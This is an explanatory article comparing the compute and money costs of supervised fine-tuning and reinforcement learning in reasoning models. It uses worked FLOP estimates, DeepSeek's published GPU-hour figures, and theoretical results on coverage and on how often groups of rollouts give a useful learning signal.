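# Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in reasoning models: does better data lower the cost of training?

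## The two training stages and the question of cost

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words of them, before it gives an answer. OpenAI popularized the idea with o1, released in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. They first train it to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then have it attempt problems itself and reinforce the attempts that succeed, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). RL is expensive, partly because the model has to generate every answer it learns from. Better worked examples might save a developer a good deal of money if they could shorten that stage, though the answer depends partly on what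 counts as a saving.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists SFT before RL for nearly all of 2026's large models with published recipes, including MiMo Flash v2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is an exception. Its developers run RL first, then use SFT to merge the results of several RL runs.

### Learning from given answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and repeating this step produces a whole answer (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). A model trained only to predict the next token in general text is called a base model. That text may include a lot of mathematics and code, but the model has not yet been trained to work through a problem and commit to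 an answer.

SFT carries on with next-token prediction, on a much smaller and more deliberate set of texts. For a reasoning model, each example is a problem together with a reasoning trace (a written-out chain of reasoning) that ends in an answer. The training procedure adjusts the model to lower a quantity called the loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the example's tokens:

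loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

Here p(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the example's t-th token, given the problem and the tokens before it. Suppose an example has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, they contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss, for a total of 5.4. Most of the loss comes from the token the model found unlikely, so training adjusts the model most strongly toward predicting that token.

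The formula doesn't account for whether the reasoning is correct. A wrong step in a trace counts as much as a right one, so the quality of what the model learns depends on whoever chose the examples. The model is also trained only on the example's text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this to behaviour cloning, an older technique that trains a system to copy an expert's actions. Its known weakness is that small departures from the expert lead to unfamiliar situations, where further errors accumulate.

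### Learning from the model's own answers

In RL, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers, and each complete answer a rollout.

Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT and RL updates contain the same term, the direction in which to change the model to make a particular answer more probable. SFT applies this term to answers from a dataset, while RL applies it to answers from the model and multiplies it by the reward. RL can therefore learn only from answers the model produces. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good solution, RL will need something like a million rollouts to find it, whereas SFT can train on it immediately if somebody has written it down. This is the main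 reason to expect the supervised stage to save work later.

A raw reward is an awkward training signal, because a score of 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves. Most current methods therefore compare each rollout with what one would expect on that problem. Older algorithms used a second neural network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates several rollouts for the same problem and scores them against one another. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers give saving on training costs as their reason for using it, since a critic is typically as large as the policy itself. The score of each rollout, its advantage, is

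advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If only the first of four rollouts on a problem reaches the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the whole first rollout more likely, including its reasoning, and the other three less likely. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

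When every reward is 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the share of correct rollouts in the group, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes as q. A correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). A rare success therefore gets a large advantage, about 2.65 when one rollout in eight is correct. If the rollouts are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about solving that problem even though the developer has paid for the whole group.

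### Where the reward comes from

People often ask about cost in terms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the original ChatGPT. In RLHF, the reward comes from human preferences, usually through a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard recipe of that period as SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then training the reward model, then RL against it. The practice of doing SFT before RL is therefore older than reasoning models.

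Most of the RL behind mathematical and coding ability instead uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. According to Lambert and Timbers, the name comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from November 2024. DeepSeek used rules of this kind to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of its model that had no supervised stage. A program compared the final answers to maths problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A second, smaller rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, points out that the reasoning trace affects the reward only through this format rule. A rollout that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning therefore scores as well as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

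The distinction matters for the question of cost because the supervised stage serves a different purpose in each case. Before RLVR, it has to make the model good enough that some of its answers pass the check. RL from preferences can work with a weaker starting model, because people can nearly always say which of two poor answers is better. Findings about one kind of RL may therefore not apply to the other, and most recent experiments on reasoning concern RLVR.

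### Accuracy and variety

The usual measure of a reasoning model is pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Evaluators estimate it by averaging over several attempts. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, generated 16 answers per question when they tracked R1-Zero's progress. A more lenient measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@k is a better guide to what RL can reinforce, since RL can only reinforce a solution that appears among the rollouts.

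Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It is the average of −log p over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. An invented case shows how it relates to the other two measures. Suppose a problem allows four opening moves, each a single token, and only move A leads to the right answer, which it always does. Three checkpoints (saved states of a model) might treat the choice like this:

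| Checkpoint | Chance of moves A, B, C, D | Entropy | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits | 25% | 68% |
| Settled on the right move | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 bits | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Settled on a wrong move | 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 bits | 1% | 4% |

Low entropy is harmless if the model puts most of its probability on the right move, but if it favors a wrong one, only about one in 25 groups of four rollouts will contain a success, and RL will have very little to reinforce. The higher-entropy checkpoint has a mediocre pass@1 but a good pass@4, which makes it a promising place to start RL. Supervised training changes both accuracy and entropy, so a developer who looks only at pass@1 will miss the change in entropy.

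Majority voting differs from pass@k, though published results often report them together. Majority voting selects the most common answer without knowing which is correct, while pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that the model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, with one answer each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%.

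### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

That short announcement is also the main public account of how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI described a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought, and called the process "highly data-efficient". A chart with compute on a logarithmic scale showed accuracy on the AIME rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for RL. OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used, where the reward came from, how much compute the training took, or whether a supervised stage on worked solutions came first.

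OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that further RL on programming problems, starting from the o1 checkpoint, raised the model's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 1807. This is good evidence that more RL helped, but the paper does not discuss supervised data. The system card for a later model, o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025), describes the pretraining data only as a mix of public data and custom in-house datasets.

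OpenAI did describe one SFT-then-RL sequence for these models in some detail, in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which aimed to make them safer. The company first trained an o1-style model to be helpful. It then had a model answer prompts that included the relevant safety policy, removed the policy from the prompts, and fine-tuned on the resulting examples so that the model would recall the policy by itself. Finally, it applied RL with a reward model. OpenAI said that the supervised step gave the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning", and others make much the same argument about mathematics. But OpenAI published no comparison showing how much RL the model would have needed without that step.

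OpenAI also chose to hide o1's raw chain of thought from users, and named competitive advantage among its reasons. Outside researchers therefore cannot inspect those traces or use them as SFT examples. They can do both with DeepSeek-R1, which became the common starting point. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes one researcher's view that almost all the 2025 work on RL for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Most of the evidence on the cost question comes from open models, often with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which a university group can afford to train repeatedly. Frontier companies may well know more about how the two stages interact at large scale, but have published little of it.

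### Three versions of the claim

Supporters of a careful supervised stage argue that RL learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds learns slowly while its developer pays for every failure. They say worked examples raise the success rate beforehand, and better examples leave less RL to do. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, say that SFT ensures a "dense reward signal for RL from the start". They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 46,000 problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1, then applied RL. Even with the RL cut from 500 steps to 50, the model did better on maths benchmarks than published methods that blend SFT and RL, and it used less compute. However, all the methods shared the same training set, so the result is evidence about how to combine the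 stages more than about which examples to choose.

RL can also work with no supervised stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME through RL alone, so for a strong enough base model the question is what SFT saves or adds. DeepSeek's researchers then asked whether performance could be improved further "or convergence accelerated" by adding a small amount of high-quality data. Better performance and faster convergence are different benefits, and lower training cost is a third. They are best treated as separate claims, since an experiment can support one and leave the others open.

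One claim is that RL reaches the same score sooner. To test it, researchers fix a target, say 60% on a maths benchmark, and measure how much RL each of two supervised checkpoints needs to reach it. Papers often count training steps, but a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers, so a saving in steps can shrink or vanish when training is measured in tokens or compute.

Another is that RL ends at a higher score. To test this, researchers have to train both checkpoints until they stop improving, or at least for the same large budget. A checkpoint can easily pass the speed test and fail this one, because SFT may have raised its accuracy while narrowing the range of solutions it tries. It may then lead for the first hundred steps but level off below one that started with a lower score, which short experiments will miss.

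Whoever pays for training cares most about whether better data lowers the total cost, which includes making or buying the examples, the SFT run and the RL run. Suppose, with invented figures and an equal SFT cost left out of both totals, that a plain dataset costs $5,000 and leads to a $100,000 RL run, while a carefully selected one costs $50,000 and leads to a $60,000 run with the same final score. RL is 40% cheaper with the selected dataset, but the total rises from $105,000 to $110,000. If the developer uses each dataset for two models, the selected one costs less overall, at $170,000 against $205,000. Generating traces from a stronger model also costs money. That cost cancels out in Limozin and colleagues' comparison because every method used the same traces, but a comparison with RL straight from a base model would require deciding how much of it to charge to the supervised stage.

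## What each stage costs

Outsiders can estimate the cost of the SFT and RL runs fairly well, because it depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes, and researchers often publish both. The cost of the data is harder to estimate.

### Counting operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs per token, or 2ND for a text of D tokens. This is the compute for a forward pass, which produces predictions but leaves the parameters unchanged.

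To learn from the text, the training software also runs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. This takes about 4ND operations, twice as many as the forward pass, because the software makes two calculations at every layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. The software then uses the second result in its calculations for the preceding layer.

Limozin and colleagues use these rules to compare training methods:

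SFT example: 2ND (forward) + 4ND (backward) = 6ND

RL rollout: 2ND (generation) + 6ND (training) = 8ND

In RL the model first has to write the answer, usually using software built for fast generation. The training software then processes the whole answer again, which is why the forward pass appears twice. Per token, RL takes only a third more computing than SFT. Its total computing is high because it needs a fresh set of answers at every step, whereas SFT goes over a fixed set of examples a few times.

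The rules are approximate. They leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows quickly with length and becomes substantial for very long answers. Some versions of RL also compare each rollout with a reference model, which adds another forward pass and raises the total compute to 10ND. Limozin and colleagues dropped that comparison, and they count only answer tokens, not prompt tokens.

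### How many RL steps the supervised stage has to save

The SFT dataset has 46,000 traces, which average 4,200 tokens each. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one trace therefore takes 6 × 7 billion × 4,200, or about 1.76 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. The model went through the dataset three times, for a total of 138,000 traces and 2.43 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 24.3 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOPs).

Each RL step used 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, for a total of 1,024. The rollouts also averaged 4,200 tokens, so each took 8 × 7 billion × 4,200, or about 2.35 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and a whole step took 0.24 exaFLOPs.

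| Item | ExaFLOPs | Equivalent in RL steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, three passes over the data | 24.3 | 101 |
| One RL step | 0.24 | 1 |
| Short RL run | 12.0 | 50 |
| Full RL run | 120 | 500 |

In compute alone, this SFT stage pays for itself only if it saves about 100 RL steps. The general formula is

break-even steps = (6 × traces × passes × trace length) / (8 × rollouts per step × rollout length)

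Model size cancels out, so a model ten times as large would have the same break-even point with the same settings. The break-even point depends heavily on the number of traces. A dataset of 1,000 traces of this length would take about as much compute as two RL steps, so almost any benefit would make up for it. The break-even point also depends on the size of each step. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, normally used 768 rollouts per step, and at that size the same SFT run would have to save 135 steps to break even.

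The formula also assumes that rollouts are equally long with and without SFT, which is often wrong. A model that has learned from DeepSeek-R1's long traces writes long answers too. Limozin and colleagues' model started RL at about 5,000 tokens per answer and gradually came down to about 3,700. Rollouts averaged 2,200 tokens in LUFFY, a method that mixes expert traces into RL and starts from the base model. Suppose that RL alone, with 2,200-token rollouts, took 500 steps and 63 exaFLOPs to reach some target. With the same total compute, SFT would leave enough for only about 160 steps of RL with 4,200-token rollouts, so it would have to save about 340 steps to avoid increasing the total.

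When Limozin and colleagues shortened RL to 50 steps, scores on their maths benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points, and they saved 108 exaFLOPs, more than four times the compute used for SFT. But they also raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) fivefold for the short run, and they did not run RL on the base model without SFT, so the result doesn't show how many of the 450 steps SFT made unnecessary.

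### Making and choosing the traces

Generating the traces also took compute. Limozin and colleagues leave this out, but the same rules give a rough estimate. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Generating 46,000 traces of 4,200 tokens would therefore take 2 × 37 billion × 4,200 × 46,000 FLOPs, or about 14 exaFLOPs. Adding that to the SFT run moves the break-even point from about 100 RL steps to 160.

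This is a low estimate because it counts only the traces kept in the dataset. Traces with wrong answers or more than 8,192 tokens were discarded, and the long ones each took at least about twice as much compute to generate as an average trace. If the discarded traces used as many tokens as the kept ones, the break-even point would rise to about 220 steps. However, the traces are free to download, and each project's share of the compute used to generate them is small when several projects use them.

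The compute needed for filtering depends on the filter. A program can check final answers using very little. Having a 7-billion-parameter model read and score each of these 46,000 traces once takes about 2.7 exaFLOPs, or roughly the compute of 11 RL steps. Careful selection often means reading many traces to keep a few, and choosing the same number from a pool ten times as large would take 27 exaFLOPs, slightly more than the SFT run.

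### From operations to money

Developers rent chips by the hour, and a chip performs far fewer operations per hour when it generates text than when it trains on text. During training, the text already exists, so the chip can process all its tokens at once. During generation, the model must produce each token before it can start the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Generating many answers at once helps, but a few very long ones can delay the rest.

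Engineers have found ways to reduce the waste. DeepSeek's system drafts several tokens at a time, which shortens the wait for the longest answers, and runs slow checks, such as executing code, in the background. Khatri and colleagues used some chips to generate answers and others to train the model. When the generating chips no longer stopped for each update, training became considerably more efficient and reached about the same final performance.

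To estimate companies' costs, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining and SFT use 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and that RL uses 5% to 20%. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. The break-even point depends heavily on these assumptions. With mid-range values from the main text (about 23% for SFT and 10% for RL), each operation in RL costs 2.3 times as much as one in SFT, and the supervised stage has to save about 44 steps to break even. With the appendix's range for RL, it has to save about 14.

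However, generating the traces is slow for the same reason. If the teacher model also runs at 10% of the chip's theoretical speed, generating them still takes as much chip time as 59 RL steps, and the break-even point returns to about 100. Counting FLOPs therefore overstates the chip time SFT needs relative to RL, but not the chip time needed to generate the traces.

Computing for these experiments is cheap. An Nvidia H800 chip running at 10% of its theoretical speed and costing $2 an hour would complete the 500 RL steps for about $680. At 23%, the SFT run would cost about $60. Human checking would cost far more. If people earning an assumed wage of $50 an hour spent one minute on each of the 46,000 traces, they would cost about $38,000, more than fifty times as much as the RL run. RL savings on a single model of this size could not cover that. But the cost of checking doesn't grow with the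 size of the model, while the cost of each RL step does, so the same work could be well worth the cost for a developer with a much larger model.

### Experiments and failed runs

A developer rarely knows in advance which dataset is best. Testing four candidates the size of Limozin and colleagues' dataset, by fine-tuning on each and then running 100 RL steps, would take about 194 exaFLOPs, more than the 145 needed for one complete run with SFT and 500 RL steps. Shorter tests would take less compute but might give misleading results. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more.

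Experiments also take up most of the computing budget at AI companies. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. The rest included spending on trial runs, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins of error and cover pretraining as well as later stages, but a saving in the final RL run affects only part of what a company spends.

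Some of the experiments fail outright. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) in all, including 100,000 for their largest run. They first tested design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. Some of these problems have little to do with data quality. They raised the estimated ceiling on the model's performance from 52% to 61% of problems solved by using more precise arithmetic in its last layer.

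### DeepSeek's bill

DeepSeek is one of the few developers of large reasoning models that have published what their training stages cost. Its *Nature* paper gives the GPU-hours for R1-Zero (the version trained by RL alone), for creating the SFT data and for R1 itself. The research group Epoch AI estimated the pretraining cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying both versions.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
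|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | about 2,660,000 | $5.3 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The pretraining figure also provides a check on the FLOP rules. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Spread over 2.66 million GPU-hours, that is about 23% of the theoretical speed Denain and Wu give for the low-precision arithmetic DeepSeek used. This percentage is within the range they assume.

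R1 took 60,000 fewer GPU-hours than R1-Zero, and creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU-hours. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from the SFT data, because DeepSeek did not set up the two runs as a comparison. R1 also had to learn to write and to follow general instructions, and DeepSeek did not measure how long each model took to reach the same score. Its figure for R1 also doesn't separate SFT from RL.

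R1-Zero was also part of the preparation for R1. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes its role as seeding the reasoning behaviors for the full run. If R1-Zero's compute is counted toward the supervised data, producing that data took 106,000 GPU-hours, more than two and a half times as much as the R1 run it supported. The figure falls to 5,000 GPU-hours if R1-Zero is treated as a research project that DeepSeek would have run anyway. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they give opposite impressions of whether the supervised stage took much compute.

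The total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, also leaves out salaries and earlier trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on a different type of chip. This total is about 5.5% of the pretraining cost. If better data had cut R1's 41,000 GPU-hours by 40%, DeepSeek would have saved about $33,000, or 0.6% of the total cost including pretraining.

### RL's share at the frontier

RL has since become a much larger expense for the leading companies. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Lambert shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training (all training after pretraining, including RL) rises from 5% to 55%.

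These are an outside firm's estimates, and the post-training category covers more than RL. But if RL accounted for most of it, a 40% saving would free up roughly a fifth of the two companies' computing. A smaller company can have a similar balance if it starts from someone else's model. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reports that post-training and RL took 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, a coding model that the company Cursor built on the open model Kimi K2.5.

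Frontier models also use far more total compute than academic work. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly use no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a clarification that this includes RL. That limit is about 700,000 times the compute in Limozin and colleagues' full SFT and RL run.

At this scale, much of the money goes to things 8ND leaves out. Checking a math answer takes almost no compute, but for tasks without a simple check, developers often use another language model as the grader, which needs compute of its own. Agentic tasks also take much longer. In data Lambert shows from one day of a Microsoft AI training run, the median rollout took 7 minutes for math and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Chips may sit idle for part of that time while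 the model's code runs.

RL also has data costs, because it needs environments, which are the tasks, software and scoring rules the model practices with. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A comparison that includes the cost of traces for the supervised stage should therefore also include the cost of environments for RL.

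### Diminishing returns within an RL run

So far, every RL step has counted the same, but later steps usually bring smaller gains. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate of their 8-billion-parameter model on new maths problems:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling the model approaches, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of the 16,000-GPU-hour runs predicted the second half well.

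If B is 1, reaching half of the total gain takes C_mid of compute, reaching 80% takes four times as much, and reaching 90% takes nine times as much. A run that stops at 90% therefore uses only a ninth of its compute on the first half of the total gain. If the rest of the curve kept its shape, a supervised stage that replaced only that first half would save 11% of the RL compute. To save much more, it would also have to make the later climb faster. If B is 2, the first half would take a third of the compute in a run that stops at 90%.

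Khatri and colleagues usually left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their curve fits because including them made the fits less stable, but the supervised stage might help most in that period. They also fitted each curve for a fixed model and fixed training data, though the starting model can considerably change how much compute RL needs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that a larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

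## How the starting model affects the speed of reinforcement learning

How much compute RL needs depends partly on how often the starting model already succeeds. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed, so SFT can save RL compute by making such groups rarer.

### How often a group of rollouts is useful

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and the developer generates a group of G rollouts. All of them are correct with probability p^G, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group contains both right and wrong answers, so

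chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance of solving the problem | Useful groups | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% cuts the rollouts per useful group from 104 to 14. Going on to 50% only cuts them to 8. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from problems that the model almost never solves. (Counting groups is a fair measure here because GRPO rescales the rewards. The average squared advantage is 1 in every useful group, whether one rollout in eight is correct or four.)

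Larger groups don't solve the problem. With 64 rollouts per group and a 1% success rate, 47% of groups are useful, but getting one useful group takes 135 rollouts on average.

Filtering helps more. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, generates extra groups and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, as Yu, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The developer still has to generate the discarded rollouts but doesn't have to train on them. By the rules in the previous section, generation takes 2ND of the 8ND for a rollout, so discarding a group before training saves three quarters of its compute. At a 1% success rate, a useful group then takes about as much compute as four ordinary groups, compared with 13 without the filter. SFT therefore saves less compute when the RL algorithm already filters, though filtering saves a smaller share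 of chip time than of compute because generation uses chips inefficiently.

### Why the problems have to get harder

The lower half of the table matters too. SFT raises success rates on easy problems as well as hard ones, and a problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as useless for RL as one it solves 1% of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an SFT stage raises success rates of 1%, 10% and 50% to 10%, 50% and 99%. Its effect on two sets of 1,000 problems would be:

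| Problem set | Problems at 1%, 10%, 50% before SFT | Useful groups before SFT | Useful groups after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard | 600, 300, 100 | 32% | 65% |
| Mostly easy | 100, 300, 600 | 77% | 40% |

The same SFT stage doubles the share of useful groups on the hard set and nearly halves it on the easy one. Problems chosen for the base model can become too easy after SFT, and a developer who keeps using them might wrongly conclude that SFT damaged the model's ability to learn. The comparison should also include the cost of finding or writing harder problems with reliable answers.

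Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different shares of useful groups. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, 99% of its groups are useful, but if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, none are. For a given average accuracy, the share of useful groups is highest when all problems are equally difficult for the model.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that search the web to answer questions, describes how one such system, WebSailor, deals with this. Before RL begins, its developers drop questions that every rollout answers correctly. During RL, they fill each batch by repeating questions that received both right and wrong answers, instead of generating more groups. They report that this is two to three times as fast as DAPO's filter.

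RL also raises success rates, so problems can move up the table without SFT. The starting share of useful groups applies only to the beginning of the run, which may use little of the total compute. A faster start saves much more compute when the base model succeeds so rarely that RL can hardly begin to improve it.

### What theorists have proved about coverage

The formula above takes each problem separately. Theorists have also asked how many answers any RL algorithm has to draw, given its starting model. They use the idea of coverage, which is roughly how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

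coverage coefficient = largest value of (target model's probability of an answer / starting model's probability of it)

The target model is the one that earns the most reward after a penalty for differing from the starting model. A low coefficient means good coverage. If the target model gives a solution a probability of 50% and the starting model gives it 0.1%, the coefficient is at least 500.

Foster and colleagues prove that, on some problems, an algorithm must draw a number of answers at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller. R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The bound includes exp(R/β) because a strong penalty keeps the target close to the starting model, which limits the size of the coefficient.

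The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. An algorithm can draw from the starting model until it finds the answer, or it can search through possible settings of the model, which requires a number of draws that grows exponentially with the number of features. The only other option is to check the reward of a sizeable share of all possible answers, which is infeasible for long texts.

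The result assumes a simplified model, in which training adjusts only how the model weighs a fixed set of features. It also assumes that the algorithm can learn about the model only by drawing answers from it. It is a worst-case result, which means that some problems are this hard but a particular set of maths problems may not be.

Poor coverage increases the number of answers that must be generated, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number that must be checked. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of reward checks doesn't depend on coverage. In its first phase, it draws many pairs of answers and checks a pair only if its features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. The number of answers it draws still grows with the coverage coefficient. In mathematics, a program can check an answer for almost nothing, so better coverage reduces the larger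 cost, which is generating answers. Where grading is the main expense, a better algorithm might save money that SFT would not.

SFT should usually improve coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study models trained by next-token prediction. They measure coverage by the share of answers drawn from the training distribution to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability under that distribution. They prove that keeping this share low is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They have no such proof for GRPO, and write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

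They show that next-token training improves coverage, often faster than it reduces the usual measures of prediction error. The analysis covers SFT with some caveats, and it requires that the training data contain successful answers. To see why coverage and prediction error can differ, suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare kind, and a training set of 500 examples happens to include none. A model that gives the rare kind zero probability has an infinite expected loss, yet its coverage fails on only one answer in a thousand.

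In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that longer training kept bringing the model closer to the data distribution, but its coverage sometimes got worse. The SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best starting point for RL.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, give a more direct estimate of how the starting model affects RL. If it produces the correct answer with probability α, a simple RL algorithm can raise that probability to 1 − ε with a number of scored rollouts on the order of

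(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

This formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The quantity γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. For a target of 90%, raising α from 1% to 10% reduces the sum in brackets from 110 to 20, but raising α further to 50% reduces the sum only to 12. The calculation for GRPO groups showed the same diminishing returns. The result again assumes fixed features, and also that each problem has exactly one correct answer.

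If the starting model is no better than random guessing, the number of rollouts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With ten possible tokens and an answer of six tokens, a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that a process reward, which checks the answer after every token, avoids this growth. In this example, the model would need about ten guesses per token, or 60 in all. Process rewards could therefore partly replace SFT on very hard problems, but developers rarely have one that is both cheap and reliable.

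Good coverage at the start also doesn't guarantee fast RL. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case in which the starting model needs at most six draws on average to produce the best answer, yet the number of steps REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO, needs grows exponentially as the required accuracy rises. Early in training, the best answer becomes extremely rare even though the average reward keeps rising, and progress then stalls for a long time. This can happen because REINFORCE changes common answers faster than rare ones, so a common answer with a fairly good reward can crowd out a rarer one with the best reward. A penalty for drifting from the base model doesn't prevent this.

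The construction depends on rewards that give partial credit. With one prompt and a reward of either 0 or 1, the average reward equals the chance of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. The theorem therefore applies less directly to maths training with right-or-wrong rewards, although real models learn from many problems at once and could still get worse at some of them.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose replacing the reference model in the drift penalty with the current model from time to time, which some developers, including DeepSeek, already do. They prove that when simplified versions of GRPO use these resets on models with fixed features, the number of samples and steps needed depends on the starting model's coverage. The amount of compute a better SFT checkpoint saves may therefore depend on the RL algorithm.

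### When a cold start helps

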